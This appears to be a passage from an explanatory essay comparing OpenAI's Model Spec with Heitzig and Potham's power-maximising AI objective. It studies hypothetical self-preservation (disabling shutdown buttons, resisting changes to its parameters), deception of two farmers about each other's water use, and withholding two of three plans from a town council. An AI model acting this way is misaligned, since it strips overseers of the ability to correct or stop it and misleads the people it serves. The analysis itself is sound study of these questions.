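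How the AI handles being switched off is more troubling. Heitzig and Potham imagine a person who can achieve more with the AI's help than without it, and an AI that can disable the buttons for pausing and destroying it. The AI usually leaves the pause button working, because it gives the person another option and she can undo a pause. It disables that button if it predicts that she will press it too often, or if she would lose too much power during a pause. In most cases it disables the button that would destroy it, because pressing that button would end its help for good.

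The more an AI can do for people, the more reason it has to prevent them from pausing it. In Asimov's story, Calvin explained the Machines' self-protection in much the same way. But OpenAI's root rule requires a GPT model to accept a legitimate order to shut down, even if it is sure that the order is a mistake.

Heitzig and Potham also expect that the AI might manipulate what people believe about each other. Suppose two farmers share a well that will run dry if both pump freely, and each will hold back only if he thinks the other is doing so. The AI could tell each farmer that the other has already cut his use. Both would still have water next year, and so more options, but the AI would have tricked them into using less. Heitzig and Potham propose penalizing the AI for any gap between how people expect each other to act and how the AI predicts they will act. The penalty would discourage this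 lie, but not lies about other subjects.

The AI could unintentionally become more powerful than the people it helps. If it does research and shares all its findings, some may be useful only to the AI because nobody else can understand them. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this is a problem when people's power is growing as well. On Pettit's view it could be, because people may gain options and still have less control over whoever could take those options away.

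They are similarly unsure whether it is undesirable for the AI to manipulate people and resist shutdown, since it would do these things only when they raised people's total power. That defence relies on the AI's measure of power being right. People who want to destroy the AI may have noticed something the measure leaves out, and if the AI disabled the button, it would stop them from acting on it. Heitzig and Potham do call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach, and for tests with real people.

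### One plan out of three

We can test both approaches on the town's planner, which found three good plans and showed the council only one. Under the Model Spec, a model that sees several reasonable ways to do a task should briefly explain the important trade-offs if it has reason to think the user would want to compare the options, as a council deciding the future of its town obviously would. If the planner left out two plans because it had inferred from past votes that the council dislikes high taxes, it should also tell the council about that assumption.

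This requirement is a default, so the planner's developer could tell it to show a single plan. That might be proper, for example if the council had already picked a plan and only wanted to know its cost. It would be improper if the developer earned more from one plan than from the others. The instruction might be the same in both cases, so the model would have to work out the reason for it.

Under Heitzig and Potham's objective, the answer depends on how well the AI thinks the council chooses. They prove that the AI would offer fewer options to people who choose badly. Suppose that the three plans are the only possible goals, and that the council is *E* times as likely to pick the plan that suits its goal as to pick any particular other one. With *k* plans on the table and ζ = 2, the council's power is

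I = log₂ [k × (E / (E + k − 1))²]

A single plan always gives 0 bits, and three plans would give about 1.58 bits if the council never made mistakes. The best number of plans depends on *E*.

| How well the council chooses | What the AI shows |
|---|---|
| E above about 3.45, so it would pick the right plan out of three more than 63% of the time | All three plans |
| E between about 2.41 and 3.45 | Two plans |
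| E below about 2.41, so it would pick the wrong plan out of two more than 29% of the time | One plan |

An AI with a low opinion of the council would therefore behave like the planner, even while aiming to protect the council's power. The formula for *I* also gives no reason to prefer one single plan to another, since each gives 0 bits. The plan worth 10 might leave residents with more options in later years, which *L* would count, but the calculation leaves out how much the council values a plan.

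OpenAI judges whether its models follow the Spec. But a councillor who has read the Spec could ask the planner what else it considered, and complain if the answer revealed two more plans. The other approach leaves the judging to the AI, which calculates people's power from its model of the world. Heitzig and Potham worry about "wishful thinking", since training might produce a world model that is convenient but wrong. A councillor could look up the value of ξ, but she could not check the AI's estimate of her competence without data on how councils choose.

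The designers of such an AI would set ξ and the other numbers, just as OpenAI sets the Spec, but they might find the numbers harder to change later. If the AI calculated that new numbers would leave people with less power by its present measure, it would have some reason to resist the change.

### A duty or a goal

The AI's reasons for resisting shutdown come from having human power as a goal. Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI could instead treat the measure *L* as a constraint. It would pursue some other goal, such as answering questions well, but could not let *L* decrease over time or fall below its starting level. They note that this constraint might be impossible to satisfy. A drought can reduce people's power whatever the AI does. An AI that had to keep *L* from falling for any reason would also have a duty much like the ban on inaction in Asimov's First Law, so it would again have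 a reason to keep itself running.

A narrower duty, covering only the AI's own effects, might forbid it to leave anyone with less power than they would have if the AI were switched off. This duty and the goal of increasing people's power give different results.

| | Duty not to reduce anyone's power | Goal of increasing people's power |
|---|---|---|
| Showing one good plan out of three | Permits it, since the council has at least as many options as it would have without an adviser | Forbids it if the AI thinks the council chooses well |
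| Switching the AI off | Gives the AI no reason to resist | Gives the AI a reason to resist if people need its help |
| Taking the last parking spaces for a user | Forbids it if other drivers end up with fewer options | Permits it if enough people gain enough |
| Teaching someone who only wants the answer | Does not require it | Favours it if the skill would be useful later |

The duty is safer, but it requires little of an adviser. A developer who wanted the AI to show the council all three plans would have to add a rule about conduct, such as the Model Spec's default on showing trade-offs. The goal could produce better advice without a separate rule for every situation, but an AI that pursued it would have reasons to overrule people for the sake of their own power.

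The duty also has a weakness, because its baseline can move. If the assistant were switched off, the driver who has forgotten how to navigate would have less power than she had before she started using it. Compared with that reduced level, almost any help counts as a gain, so an AI that made people dependent could meet the duty more easily every year. To prevent this, the baseline would have to be what she could do if she had never come to rely on the assistant. A company could estimate this by regularly testing how well its users manage without the assistant and comparing their results with those of similar people who seldom use one.
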